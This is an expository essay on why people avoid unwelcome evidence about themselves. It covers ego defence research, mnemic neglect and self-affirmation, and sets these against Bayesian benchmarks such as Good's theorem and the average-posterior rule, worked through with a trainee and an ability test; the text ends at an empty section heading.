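# Modelling agents that avoid unwelcome evidence, and where Bayesian updating fails

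## What it means to avoid unwelcome evidence

Information avoidance is behaviour by which people keep themselves from learning something that they could easily learn. Some people at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited and incurable disorder of the brain, refuse a test that is free, accurate and anonymous. Some investors stop looking at their portfolios when the market falls. Offer, Oglanova and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence and predictors of medical information avoidance*, pooled 92 studies and six survey datasets covering 564,497 people in 25 countries, and found that about 30% avoided medical information or were likely to. The rate was 24% for diabetes, which patients can manage, and about 40% for Huntington's and Alzheimer's, which nobody can yet cure. (The Alzheimer's figure rests on three studies and could be almost anything.)

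The usual theory of decision making has trouble explaining why people avoid unwelcome evidence. On that theory, information is valuable to the extent that it improves decisions, and useless information does no harm because a person can ignore it. Nobody should go out of their way to avoid information unless ignorance gives them an advantage over somebody else. The theory centres on the Bayesian agent, an idealised decision maker who holds beliefs as probabilities and revises them by a fixed rule when evidence arrives. A modeller has to work out how much of people's avoidance such an agent can reproduce, and what to change where it cannot.

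### Which kinds of ignorance count

Most ignorance does not come from avoiding information. Nobody has read most of what is in the nearest library, and this needs no special explanation. *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017), a review of the economic and psychological research, therefore covers only what it calls active information avoidance. To count, a person must know that the information is available, and must either have free access to it or be someone who would decline it even if access were free.

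People can avoid information they know is available whether or not they know its content. A lecturer may know that the university has collected her student ratings, but not whether they are good, and choose not to look. Someone whose bank account is empty may know the balance more or less exactly and still prefer not to log in and see it.

The second condition is harder to apply because it concerns what a person would do if things were different. If a patient skips an expensive medical test, the reason may be the price, dread of the result, or both, and he may even use the price to hide the dread from himself. Golman and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,200 people at high risk of HIV. Of those who had taken a test, 18% never went back for the result, and 23% of these said they were afraid to get it. Some of the others may have stayed away only because they had to travel to get the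 result.

Experimenters can get round the problem by making the information free, or better, by charging people to avoid it, since someone who is merely busy would not pay to stay uninformed. In a study by Ganguly and Tasoff, which Golman and colleagues also describe, participants could be tested for two types of herpes virus. Five per cent were willing to give up $10 to avoid the result for the first type, and 16% for the second, a sexually transmitted infection that most of them thought more serious.

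In *Motivated ignorance, rationality, and democratic politics*, the philosopher Daniel Williams (2020) draws the same distinction by separating ignorance due to the cost of acquiring knowledge from ignorance due to the expected cost of possessing it. If the person has no idea that there is anything to know, the ignorance is inadvertent. Williams's example of avoiding knowledge for the second reason is an unopened letter. John Locke described the same habit in 1689, in a man who leaves a letter unread because he expects bad news, and called it "a lazy ignorance". "Lazy" seems the wrong word, because opening a letter takes almost no effort and the man dreads knowing what it says.

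The economic theory of rational inattention is easy to confuse with avoidance because it also describes people who do not take in everything in front of them. *Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021) reviews this theory, in which all information is available but processing it takes mental effort. The agent chooses what to attend to by weighing better decisions against that effort. A manager setting a price, for instance, may follow demand only roughly because the better price would not be worth the effort of following it closely. She correctly interprets whatever she does take in. If the effort falls, she attends to more, and if it falls to zero, she has no reason to miss anything useful. She never turns away from a sales figure because it is bad. Rational inattention therefore fails the second condition, and it cannot explain why a person would leave a single line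 of print unread when reading it takes almost no effort.

Inattention and laziness are a bigger problem in practice, because they produce the same observable behaviour as avoidance. In *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026) asked participants to divide money between two charities. One charity's share was fixed, and one of the two options was better for the other charity, but participants had to choose to reveal which. They had nothing to gain from ignorance and no awkward trade-off to escape, yet 13% left the information hidden. When their own money was at stake, the figure was 23%. In *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, Exley and Kessler (2021) estimate that a wish to protect one's image explains at most 19% to 34% of the avoidance in a similar and much-used task. Part of the remainder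 may still be reluctance to hear bad news, but counting every failure to reveal information as avoidance will overstate how often people avoid it.

The two conditions also leave the motive open. A union leader may decline to poll the members on management's first offer, because she bargains better if she truly does not know that they would accept it. This is active avoidance, and standard theory can explain it because her ignorance affects what the other side does. Avoidance is harder to explain when there is no other side, and the person avoids evidence about their own ability, character or worth only to spare themselves.

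The vocabulary varies between fields. *Healthcare Information Avoidance in the Context of Caring for a Child* uses "active" for direct refusals, such as turning down an appointment, and "passive" for staying silent when a question might bring out bad news. Under Golman and colleagues' conditions, a parent who knows the doctor has the answer but stays silent out of fear is avoiding it actively. In *Models of Deliberate Ignorance in Individual Choice*, Brown and Walasek use "deliberate ignorance" to mean a choice not to seek or use information that costs almost nothing and could bring large benefits. This is much the same idea, although they add that the choice need not be conscious.

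### Four ways to block evidence

The most obvious way to avoid unwelcome evidence is not to look at it. Golman and colleagues define avoidance more broadly, as any behaviour or mental process that lets a person escape the conclusion an unbiased reading of the information would lead to, and they distinguish four methods.

A person can decline to look. The lecturer never opens the page with her ratings on it.

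A person can look at evidence without attending to it, as when someone reads an article about drinking and cancer to the end and then deliberately thinks about something else. It can be hard to distinguish this from not looking, for example when a reader stops at the headline. Brock and Balloun (1967) tested behaviour near this boundary. Participants heard speeches through static, which they could clear briefly by pressing a button. Smokers pressed it more often during a speech denying that smoking causes cancer than during one affirming it, and non-smokers did the reverse.

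A person can pay attention to unwelcome evidence and still avoid it by explaining it away. For example, a researcher might read every line of the reviews of a rejected paper and conclude that the reviewers did not understand it. This conclusion may be true, which is why the method works well and why an outsider finds it hard to prove that the researcher is avoiding the evidence.

Finally, a person can accept the evidence and later forget it, even without a dramatic act of repression. Memories fade when they aren't rehearsed, and people have some choice about which ones they rehearse. For example, people may keep a certificate on the wall and throw away a letter of complaint, and years later remember the certificate rather than the letter.

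Golman and colleagues also include self-handicapping, which is hard to classify. A student who stays out late before an exam ensures in advance that a poor mark will be only weak evidence about his ability. Psychologists have a longer list of such manoeuvres, which they call defence mechanisms.

For a modeller, the important difference is when each method takes effect. The lecturer acts before she has any evidence, by choosing whether to receive it. The researcher has the evidence but goes wrong in forming a belief from it. With forgetting, the belief may be correct at first and deteriorate later. A model of one of these does not necessarily describe the others, and much of the disagreement over whether "avoidance" is compatible with Bayesian reasoning comes from people having different ones in mind.

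Bénabou and Tirole (2016), in *Mindful Economics*, treat selective attention, interpretation and memory as one mechanism. In their framework the agent receives either a good signal or a bad one, and denial means recording the bad one as good or ambiguous, or losing it. They accept that the three processes differ in the mind and the brain, but in the model all three have the same effects on belief and action. This simplification is reasonable for predicting only the eventual decision. It is less reasonable if one can ask people what their result was, because someone who has forgotten a failure will answer differently from someone who remembers it but distrusts the test. Bénabou and Tirole treat the refusal to look at evidence separately, as "strategic ignorance".

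Every model of deliberate ignorance has to specify some quantity that the ignorance increases, and Brown and Walasek classify models by that quantity. In one group it is the pleasantness of the person's beliefs. In another it is the consistency of those beliefs with each other or with the person's sense of identity. In a third, people ignore information to make better decisions, for example to keep a known bias out of a judgment. Brown and Walasek also object, fairly, that modellers often fail to distinguish the shock of hearing bad news from the condition of living with it afterwards. A patient who imagines the moment in the doctor's office may avoid a diagnosis that he would in time have got used to.

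### A trainee and a test

A trainee is deciding whether to take a demanding job. She is either able enough for it or not. These two possibilities are called *states*, which are facts that she cannot control and that determine how her choice turns out. She thinks it is 60% likely that she is able enough. This probability, held before she sees any new evidence, is her *prior*.

She can take a free, instant test whose result nobody else will see. An able candidate passes with probability 0.8, and a candidate who is not able fails with probability 0.8. The result is a *signal*, an observation whose probability depends on the true state. If every candidate passed with probability 0.5, able or not, the result would not be a signal of ability.

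Imagine 100 trainees in her position, of whom 60 are able.

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Not able | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 56 | 44 | 100 |

So before the test her chance of passing is 0.56 and her chance of failing is 0.44. Now suppose she passes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes what a Bayesian does next as two operations: set the probability of everything the evidence rules out to zero, then scale up what is left until it sums to one. A pass rules out the whole "Fail" column. What remains is 48 able trainees and 8 who are not, and 48 out of 56 is about 0.857. This is her *posterior*, the probability she gives to being able once she has seen the signal. *Bayes' rule* is the same calculation as a formula:

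P(able | pass) = (0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.48 / 0.56 ≈ 0.857

P(able | fail) = (0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.12 / 0.44 ≈ 0.273

Each fraction divides the probability of being able and getting that result by the probability of getting the result at all.

The second posterior is well above zero because the test sometimes fails able trainees. A trainee who fails and still gives herself a better than one-in-four chance of being able is therefore updating correctly, not in denial. If she accepts that the test is right 80% of the time but still puts her chances at one half, she has lowered her estimate by less than Bayes' rule requires. Without a benchmark like this, we could not distinguish reasonable doubt about a test from wishful thinking.

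It remains to say what she wants. Taking the job is worth +10 to her if she is able and −10 if she is not, and declining it is worth 0 either way. These numbers are *utilities*. They measure how strongly she prefers one outcome to another, and they are not sums of money. Their scale is arbitrary too: as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains, multiplying them all by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, leaves every choice as it was. The *expected utility* of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. With her prior of 0.6, taking the job has an expected utility of

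0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

which beats the 0 she gets from declining, so without the test she takes it. More generally, if she gives probability p to being able, the job is worth 20p − 10 to her. That is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below. After a pass it comes to about 7.1. After a fail it comes to about −4.5, and she does better to decline.

The test can therefore improve what she does, so a standard agent in her place would take it. Her utilities depend only on what happens with the job, so she gets no pleasure from believing that she is able and no pain from learning that she probably is not. Once she sees a result, Bayes' rule determines what she believes. What would have to change in the model for her to refuse the test, or to take it and not believe the result?

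## Describing the behaviour: the psychology of ego defence

Before changing the trainee's model, it helps to know how real people respond to evidence that threatens them. For more than a century, psychologists have described *ego defence*, which is any mental process that weakens a threat to a person's *self-image* (their beliefs about their own ability, character or worth) or keeps it out of awareness. Much of the early literature consists of clinical stories, and some of the best-known experiments have not replicated, so a model does not have to reproduce everything the literature describes.

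### From the Freuds to the laboratory

In 1894, Sigmund Freud wrote that the ego defends itself by rejecting an unbearable idea together with the feeling attached to it, and then behaving as if the person had never had the idea. His daughter Anna Freud collected the methods of defence in *The Ego and the Mechanisms of Defence* (1936), and textbooks still teach many of them. A textbook table, Macmillan's *Some Freudian Defense Mechanisms*, defines denial as failing to admit the existence or real meaning of threatening information, and repression as failing to remember something that causes anxiety. In rationalization, a person finds a logical excuse that hides the real motive or feeling, as when a man turned down for a date decides he wasn't attracted to the woman anyway. In projection, a person sees his own bad qualities in other people.

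The Freuds were mostly concerned with forbidden sexual and aggressive wishes. Experimental psychologists later replaced the forbidden wish with a threat to self-esteem, partly because such a threat is much easier to create in a laboratory. Roy Baumeister, Karen Dale and Kristin Sommer made this substitution explicit in their 1998 review of the evidence. They asked whether ordinary people show each of seven defence mechanisms, and whether each one protects them.

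| Mechanism | Do people do it? | Does it protect them? |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | Yes | Yes |
| Reaction formation (displaying the opposite of a feared trait) | Yes | Yes |
| Isolation (keeping a threatening thought apart from other thoughts) | Yes | Yes |
| Undoing (imagining that an event went differently) | Yes | No |
| Projection | Yes | Possibly only a by-product |
| Displacement (redirecting an impulse onto a safer target) | Weak evidence | Unclear |
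| Sublimation (turning a forbidden impulse into useful work) | No evidence | No evidence |

The reviewers found good support for denial partly because they defined it broadly, to include disputing a test or blaming bad luck as well as flatly refusing to see the facts. Some experiments show reaction formation clearly. In one by Sherman and Gorkin, described in Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), participants who failed a trick word problem in a way that implied they might be sexist later declared stronger support for affirmative action than other participants did. Projection is less straightforward. Someone who tries not to think about his own dishonesty may keep dishonesty in mind and so notice it in everyone else, without feeling any better about himself.

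Repression was not among the seven defences. In the nearest laboratory test, experimenters show people a reminder and ask them to keep the associated memory out of mind. Clark, Todorovic and colleagues report in *Forgetting as a consequence of retrieval suppression* that this can make the memory less likely to come to mind later, but that some attempts to observe the effect have failed. The memories are usually of arbitrary, unthreatening word pairs, so even a reliable effect would show only that people can suppress a memory, not that they do it to protect themselves.

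### Dissonance and the "totalitarian ego"

Leon Festinger proposed in 1957 that people find it unpleasant to hold two contradictory beliefs, and that they relieve this *cognitive dissonance* by changing one of them. In his classic 1959 experiment with James Carlsmith, participants spent an hour on dull tasks. Some then agreed, for $1 or $20, to tell the next participant that the tasks had been fun. On a scale from −5 to 5, participants who had told no lie rated the tasks at −0.45. Those who had lied for $20 gave about the same rating, but those who had lied for $1 gave 1.35. Twenty dollars was enough to justify a small lie, but $1 wasn't, so the participants paid $1 seem to have made their claim less false by coming to like the tasks.

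Festinger's original theory of dissonance did not need a self-image, since any two beliefs could clash. Greenwald and Ronis (1978) trace how later versions narrowed it, until by 1976 its leading reviewers held that people reduce dissonance only when they are personally responsible for bringing the clashing elements together. The clash is then between "I chose to do something bad or foolish" and "I am a decent and sensible person". In support of this reading, Kunda cites evidence that participants stop changing their attitudes if they get another chance to boost their self-image. An agent modelled on Festinger's version tries to keep all its beliefs consistent, including the unflattering ones. In the later version, the agent protects its belief that it is decent and sensible, and may tolerate any amount of inconsistency elsewhere.

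The experimental support is weaker than it used to look. In 2024 David Vaidis, Willem Sleegers and many collaborators published a replication with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories. Participants wrote an essay against their own opinion, and the experimenters stressed to only some of them that they were free to refuse. Those who felt free should have changed their attitudes more, because they were responsible for what they wrote, but there was no significant difference. Writing against one's own opinion did shift attitudes more than writing a neutral essay, but this may only be because people persuade themselves by writing down arguments.

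In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers (2024) replies to critics that the project tested one widely used procedure and could not refute the whole theory. Baumeister and his co-authors suggest that participants in replication projects may be less engaged, and that replicators have different incentives from the original researchers. Both points are reasonable, but a modeller now has little reason to give free choice a special role.

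In *The Totalitarian Ego* (1980), Anthony Greenwald compares the self to the regime in George Orwell's *1984*, which rewrites old records so that the Party appears always to have been right. He identifies three biases. People see themselves as more central to events than they are. They take credit for success and deny responsibility for failure, a tendency he calls "beneffectance". They also resist changing their minds, or change them without noticing.

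Greenwald's examples of these biases are more useful than the analogy. Johnston (1967) gave people scores for their two-person team but not for each member. People took credit for good scores and blamed their partner for most of the bad ones. When the score was average, they tended to assume that they had done well and their partner badly. In a study by Bem and McConnell (1970), students gave their opinion on who should control the curriculum, and a week later wrote an essay opposing it. Their opinion moved by about 10 points on a 60-point scale. Other students who had written the essay were asked to recall their opinion from a week earlier, and their answers were also wrong by about 10 points, in the direction of the new opinion. Most did not realise they had changed their minds. An agent like this cannot check whether it has updated too far or too little, because it has lost its prior.

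Greenwald finds that people take credit and resist persuasion more when the matter is personally important, although he admits that few studies had varied importance directly. He thinks these biases persist because they hold a large body of knowledge together, much as scientists protect a successful theory from awkward results, and he doesn't attribute them to a wish to feel good. If he is right, an agent could defend its self-image without getting any pleasure from it.

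### Wanted conclusions need a justification

Kunda's main point is that people cannot believe whatever they like. Someone who wants to reach a conclusion tries to build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer, and believes it "only to the extent that reason permits". So the trainee cannot simply decide that she is certainly able. She searches her memory for facts that support this conclusion and combines them into theories that support it too. She feels objective throughout because she doesn't notice that she would have found different facts if she had wanted a different answer.

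Kunda and her colleagues told some participants that extraversion leads to academic success and others that introversion does. Participants then saw themselves as having more of the trait they believed was useful. In a version with preselected extraverts and introverts, both groups' self-ratings shifted toward the desirable trait, but the extraverts always rated themselves as considerably more extraverted than the introverts did. In other studies, participants recalled more memories that fitted the desirable trait, and recalled them more quickly. This suggests that they were searching their memories and not just giving the experimenter a flattering answer.

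The shifts are usually small. When Dunning, Story and Tan told participants that either social skills or task skills were the key to business success, their self-ratings moved by at most 4.3 points on a 100-point scale. Festinger and Carlsmith's participants had called the tasks "very enjoyable" and "exciting", but then rated them only 1.35 out of 5 on average. People who endorsed a law limiting free speech became less opposed to it, but still opposed it.

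People also need some ambiguity to maintain a flattering view of themselves. They are more likely to consider themselves above average on a vague trait such as sensitivity, which they can each define by their own strengths. When experimenters supply a specific definition, the tendency shrinks. The trainee's test also leaves room for a flattering interpretation, because it fails one able candidate in five. If she fails, she can tell herself that she is one of those able candidates. She would find this harder to believe if the test failed only one able candidate in a thousand. With either test, she could not easily persuade herself that she had passed.

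Critics in the 1970s argued that none of this requires a motive, because a person who has usually succeeded has good reason to doubt the test when he fails. Kunda accepts that this explains many of the older experiments individually, but relies on others in which the experimenters changed only what participants wanted to be true. She also points out that attitude change in dissonance experiments depends on people feeling aroused, and disappears when they can attribute the arousal to something else. A purely intellectual inference should not depend on arousal in this way.

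### Forgetting criticism

Experimenters noticed early that failure affects memory. People normally remember interrupted tasks better than completed ones. But Greenwald describes experiments from the 1940s in which an interruption meant that the participant had failed, and in those experiments people remembered the completed tasks better. The tasks differed from one another in ways that might affect memory, so later researchers wanted a comparison without those differences.

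Constantine Sedikides and Jeffrey Green found that people have poor recall of feedback that threatens the self, which they call mnemic neglect. *Mnemic Neglect* (Sedikides, Green and colleagues, 2016) reviews the results. In the original experiment, published in 2000, participants took a bogus personality test. A computer then showed them 32 things they were supposedly likely to do. Half were good and half were bad. Half concerned traits central to most people's self-image, such as kindness and trustworthiness, and the rest concerned peripheral ones, such as modesty. "You would make fun of others because of their looks" is a bad, central item. Other participants read the same 32 items about a stranger called Chris. After two and a half minutes of geography questions, everyone had to write down, without warning, as many of the behaviours as they could remember.

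These are the average proportions recalled across several such experiments:

| Behaviour | About oneself | About Chris |
|---|---|---|
| Central, good | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Central, bad | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Peripheral, good | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Peripheral, bad | 0.18 | 0.18 |

People's recall is worse only for bad behaviours that concern their own central traits. Each participant saw eight of these, so the gap amounts to forgetting roughly one more of the eight. The sentences are the same in both columns, so differences in vividness can't explain the effect.

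The gap was also larger for revealing behaviours, such as often lying to one's parents (0.12), than for minor ones, such as walking off with a pen from a bank (0.06). People show the same preference when they choose what to find out. In an earlier study, Sedikides let participants pick questions to ask themselves about their own traits. They picked revealing questions to find out whether they were friendly, and uninformative ones, such as whether they went to football games, to find out whether they were unfriendly. Someone who wanted only to learn the truth would pick revealing questions in both cases.

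How well people remember criticism of themselves also depends on whether they think the trait can change. In a study by Green, Pinter and Sedikides, participants told that such traits never change recalled 18% of the bad central behaviours about themselves and 32% of those about Chris. Among participants told that the traits are easy to change, the figures were 26% and 32%. This fits the medical data, in which more people avoid learning about Huntington's disease than about diabetes.

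The forgotten items are still in memory. *Forgotten but not Gone* (Green, Sedikides and Gregg, 2008) tested whether people could recover them. When participants only had to recognise the behaviours in a list, they scored 0.88 for bad central items, whether the items were about themselves or about Chris. Scores that high could hide a small difference, but a later experiment tested recognition after 48 hours, when accuracy had dropped to between about 0.7 and 0.8, and still found no specific deficit in recognising threatening items. A model should therefore make the agent less likely to retrieve a bad signal, rather than delete the signal. The agent's apparent beliefs will then depend on how one asks about them.

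Several results are awkward for this account. The effect appears even when participants know that the feedback is imaginary. Imaginary feedback is not evidence about anybody, so participants had no belief to protect from it, though Sedikides and colleagues take the result as a sign of the effect's strength. In a study by Newman, Eccleston and Oikawa, Black students showed the effect (0.15 for themselves, 0.25 for Chris) and White students did not (0.31 and 0.29). Socially anxious people don't show it either. Much of the evidence comes from one circle of collaborators, including the finding by Zengel, Skowronski and colleagues that people also have poor recall of bad behaviour by members of their own group.

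The evidence that reassurance removes the effect is also less clear than it seems. Green and colleagues gave participants a fake creativity test and told them that they had scored at either the 31st or the 93rd percentile. The low scorers showed the usual pattern, recalling 0.30 of the bad central behaviours about themselves and 0.43 of those about Chris. The gap was no smaller for the high scorers, who recalled 0.33 and 0.48. Unlike the low scorers, they recalled good behaviours about themselves just as poorly as bad ones (0.30, against 0.47 for Chris). The high score seems to have made participants less attentive to everything about themselves, and hardly any better at remembering criticism.

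### Securing self-worth elsewhere

*Self-affirmation* tests reassurance more directly. Claude Steele proposed in 1988 that people want to think of themselves as adequate overall, so those who have just confirmed their worth in one area should have less need to defend it in another. In a typical exercise, a person writes a short essay about a value that matters to them and a time when they lived up to it.

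In *Reducing Information Avoidance Through Affirmation*, Jennifer Howell and James Shepperd applied this to people who might refuse a medical result. They ran three experiments with about 100 students each. The students picked a trait they valued, such as honesty or compassion, and wrote about a time when either they or a friend had shown it. They then watched a video about a made-up serious disorder, completed an online risk calculator, and chose whether to see their result.

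In the first experiment, fewer of the affirmed students declined. The other two experiments made the result more threatening by telling students that a high risk would mean an unpleasant follow-up examination, or that the disorder had no treatment. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Self-affirmation May Break Down Resistance to Medical Screening*, unaffirmed students declined almost twice as often when they heard that the disorder was untreatable. Affirmed students seldom declined in either case.

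This is hard to explain with the trainee's model as it stands. An essay about one's own compassion contains no information about a metabolic disorder and doesn't change what anyone could do about the result, so it shouldn't affect whether a standard agent looks.

Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. Social Science Space's *Restoring Self Worth Encourages Healthy Behaviors* (2015) describes a study of factory workers who saw a leaflet on giving up smoking. Of those who had completed an affirmation task, 59% took the leaflet, compared with 37% of the others, although those who took it may not have read it.

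Other attempts to reduce defensiveness through self-affirmation have been less successful. *The Inability of Self-affirmations to Decrease Defensive Bias* (2015) reports that affirmation did not make 110 heavy-drinking students less defensive about a message on the risks of alcohol. A 2017 trial of online feedback for drinkers, *Self Affirmation Based Enhancement of Risks Harms Feedback*, found weak benefits in men, but affirmed women intended to cut down less. *Effects of a Self-affirmation Intervention on Responses to Bowel Cancer Screening Information* randomised 242 adults to four groups and found no overall effect on anxiety, acceptance of the message or intention to be screened. When the researchers combined the two affirmed groups and compared them with the controls, the affirmed participants were less anxious and more willing to be screened, but this is weaker evidence because the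 effect appeared only in some comparisons.

Affirmation has failed most clearly in politics. Eight research teams combined eleven experiments on whether it reduces partisan bias in areas such as factual beliefs and conspiracy theories. Among people who should feel threatened according to the theory, the pooled effect was 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from −0.011 to 0.006. Perhaps the questions weren't threatening enough for affirmation to help, but it would still be a mistake to build a model in which it always works. The three successful experiments on medical results were also small.

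### Early attempts to write defence down as a process

Most of these theories describe when people defend themselves but give little detail about the steps involved. Kenneth Colby, a psychoanalyst who took up computing, tried to supply those steps in the early 1960s by writing a program that simulated a neurosis. Margaret Boden describes the program in *Artificial Intelligence and Natural Man* (1977). Colby based it on a woman in long-term analysis and stored her beliefs as short sentences, such as "I hate father" and "I must love father", each with a number for its emotional charge.

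The program searched related beliefs for conflicts, such as "I hate father" and "I must love father". A conflict between strongly charged beliefs raised another number, which represented danger. If the danger was too great, the program changed part of the sentence before expressing the belief. Swapping the subject and the object gives "Father hates me", which is projection. Reversing the verb gives "I love father", and changing the object might give "I hate the boss". In 1964 Colby published a paper titled *Experimental Treatment of Neurotic Computer Programs*.

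Others took up the approach. In *Computer simulation of a model of neurotic defense processes*, Moser, von Zeppelin and Schneider (1970) wrote their own theory of defence as a set of algorithms. Suppes, in *On the Generation and Classification of Defence Mechanisms*, generalised the idea by treating a defence mechanism as a function that takes an unconscious proposition and returns a conscious one. Colby moved on to paranoia. *Motivation and Intensionality in a Computer Simulation Model* (Faught, 1977) describes a later program that played a paranoid patient in a psychiatric interview and reacted to threatening or shameful situations. It scanned the interviewer's remarks for any hint that the patient was inadequate. In Colby's theory, such a patient escapes the shame by blaming somebody else.

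Unlike most verbal theories, these programs specify a trigger and a transformation, but they are much less useful for predicting what the trainee will believe after a failed test. A program that stores "I am able" as a sentence with an emotional charge doesn't store the probability that the sentence is true, so it can't treat a test that is right 80% of the time differently from one that is right 99% of the time. It can also rewrite the sentence without any justification for the new version, whereas Kunda's participants needed one. Finally, the program has to read the threatening belief to disguise it, which is also a problem for models of forgetting.

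### What a model should match

The evidence supports four regularities, some more firmly than others.

- Defence should increase with the importance of the trait and with how much the evidence reveals about it. The trainee should defend her ability more than her modesty.
- The agent should need a pretext. Vague traits and unreliable tests should allow more distortion than precise ones.
- Reality should limit the distortion. Beliefs should shift towards what the agent wants and usually stop well short of it, so a model in which the agent picks its favourite belief is wrong.
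- Securing self-worth elsewhere should sometimes make the agent more willing to face the evidence. The size of this effect should be adjustable and able to go to zero, given how often experimenters have failed to find it.

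## Setting the benchmark: why a standard Bayesian agent takes free evidence

A standard Bayesian agent has no use for ego defence, and where that defence means refusing evidence, there is a proof. In a short 1967 note, the statistician I. J. Good showed that such an agent never does worse, on average, by looking at free evidence before she decides. Philosophers call this Good's theorem, but Frank Ramsey had already proved much the same result in a note he left unpublished. *Janina Hosiasson and the value of evidence* (2024) draws attention to another early version, which Hosiasson published in 1931.

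### Good's theorem

The theorem rests on the fact that a person who has looked at evidence can still ignore it. Before the test, the trainee can plan either to take the job or to decline it. If she will see the result before deciding, she has four possible plans. The table shows how each plan turns out for the 100 trainees in her position.

| Plan | Able trainees who take the job | Other trainees who take the job | Expected utility |
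|---|---|---|---|
| Take it whatever the result | 60 | 40 | 2 |
| Decline it whatever the result | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Take it only after a pass | 48 | 8 | 4 |
| Take it only after a fail | 12 | 32 | −2 |

The two plans she had without the test are still available with it, so the best of the four plans cannot be worse than the best of those two. She expects 2 without the test and 4 with it, so she would pay up to 2 for the test.

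In reality she sees her result and then does whatever looks best, rather than committing to a plan beforehand. The proof that this is just as good takes three steps.

1. Take the action that is best without the signal. Its expected utility is the average of what it is worth after each possible result, weighted by the chance of that result. For taking the job, this is 0.56 × 7.14 + 0.44 × (−4.55) = 2.
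2. After each result, the agent picks the action that is best given that result. It is at least as good, given that result, as the action from step 1. After a pass she still takes the job, which is worth 7.14. After a fail she declines, and gets 0 instead of −4.55.
3. Average over the results again. Since she does at least as well after each one, she does at least as well overall: 0.56 × 7.14 + 0.44 × 0 = 4.

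In symbols, with s for a result and a for an action:

Σₛ P(s) · maxₐ EU(a | s) ≥ maxₐ Σₛ P(s) · EU(a | s) = maxₐ EU(a)

In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to a government that wants to maximise total income. It can impose one tax regime on the whole country, or give each state the regime that maximises that state's income. The second policy cannot produce a lower total, because no state's income is lower under it.

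The two sides are equal when the result could not change what the agent does. With this test, that is true for any trainee whose prior is above 0.8 or below 0.2. A trainee who is 90% sure that she is able will still be 69% sure after failing, so she will take the job either way. She has no reason either to take the test or to refuse it. So a standard agent may well skip free evidence, but she will not pay to skip it, whereas some participants in the herpes study did.

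The theorem is about averages, so some people can still end up worse off for having looked at the evidence. Of the 100 trainees, 12 are able but fail the test and turn down a job that would have suited them. Together they lose 120 units of utility. The test also keeps 32 trainees out of a job they could not do, which saves them 320 units. The net gain is 200 units, or 2 per trainee, which is the value of the test.

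### The average-posterior rule

Bayes' rule also restricts what the trainee can expect to believe after the test. An able trainee either passes or fails, so the probability of being able splits into two parts:

P(able) = P(pass) × P(able | pass) + P(fail) × P(able | fail)

A Bayesian who passes adopts P(able | pass) as her new belief, and one who fails adopts P(able | fail). The right-hand side is therefore the average of her possible posteriors, weighted by how likely she is to end up with each, and it equals her prior. This is the *average-posterior rule*, which statisticians know as the martingale property. For the trainee,

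0.56 × 0.857 + 0.44 × 0.273 = 0.48 + 0.12 = 0.6

A standard Bayesian agent cannot expect a test to make her more or less confident on average, because if she did, she should already have adjusted her confidence.

The rule doesn't determine how many people get good news. For example, suppose 99% of able trainees and 90% of the others pass an easy test. About 95 trainees in 100 pass, and their confidence that they are able rises from 0.6 to 0.62. The other five drop to 0.13. A test can slightly raise nearly everyone's confidence as long as the few who fail lose much more.

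The trainee calculates this average with her own probabilities, which may be wrong. Suppose every trainee gives herself a 60% chance of being able, but only 30% of them are. Then only 38% will pass the original test, and if they all update perfectly, their average confidence will fall from 0.6 to about 0.49. An experimenter who sees confidence fall after a test cannot conclude from this alone that people gave too much weight to bad news, because they may have been overconfident at the start.

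### Fishing for compliments

Suppose now that the trainee would like to believe she is able, whether or not she is. She won't misread evidence, but she can choose whom to ask. A kind mentor seems a better choice than a harsh one. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought a strategy like this could work, and suggested that someone trying to believe in God might read books by believers and avoid books by atheists.

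Salow, in *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, argues that a person cannot bias an inquiry towards a claim if she knows what she is doing. He calls an inquiry biased towards a claim if the evidence for that claim should, on average, be stronger afterwards than before. The attempt fails because she also knows how she selected her evidence. Say the mentor praises every able trainee and three-quarters of the rest. The trainee has a 90% chance of hearing praise, but praise raises her confidence only to 0.67 because she knows how freely the mentor gives it. If she hears none, she knows that she is not able. Her average confidence is still 0.6.

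Salow makes the same point about a jury that has heard only the prosecution. The case sounds damning, but the jurors knew it would, since prosecutors leave out whatever helps the defendant. If the case is weaker than they expected, it should make them less sure of his guilt. Similarly, if you ask a loyal friend to tell you if you are popular and to say nothing if you aren't, your friend's silence should make you less sure that you are. Salow writes that when people fish openly for compliments, "the nice words will become less meaningful, and their absence more painful."

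More elaborate schemes fail too. Suppose you know that a coin is either fair or biased towards heads, and you would like evidence of bias. You decide to toss it until heads outnumber tails, which is bound to happen eventually. But if it takes 99 tosses, you will have 50 heads and 49 tails, which is what a fair coin would tend to produce.

Salow allows that a person can aim for a particular level of confidence. If the trainee wants only to be at least 90% sure that she is able, and doesn't care how confident she is otherwise, her best test passes every able trainee and one in six of the rest. It gives her a two-thirds chance of reaching exactly 0.9 and a one-third chance of learning that she is not able. No test can give her a higher chance of reaching her target, because her expected confidence after the test would then exceed her current 0.6. An agent who wants to reach some threshold will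 therefore choose between tests in a way that looks biased, even though it updates perfectly.

He also sets aside some methods people can use to improve their opinion of themselves. They can exploit their own irrationality, for instance by printing flattering arguments in a clean font and unflattering ones in Comic Sans. They can act in ways that are themselves evidence, as when someone who fears lung cancer decides whether to smoke. And they can exploit forgetting, by asking a friend to tell them in a year that they are popular and expecting to have forgotten the request by then. An agent who reads her evidence correctly, remembers it and knows how she got it cannot plan to improve her opinion of herself.

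### What the proof takes for granted

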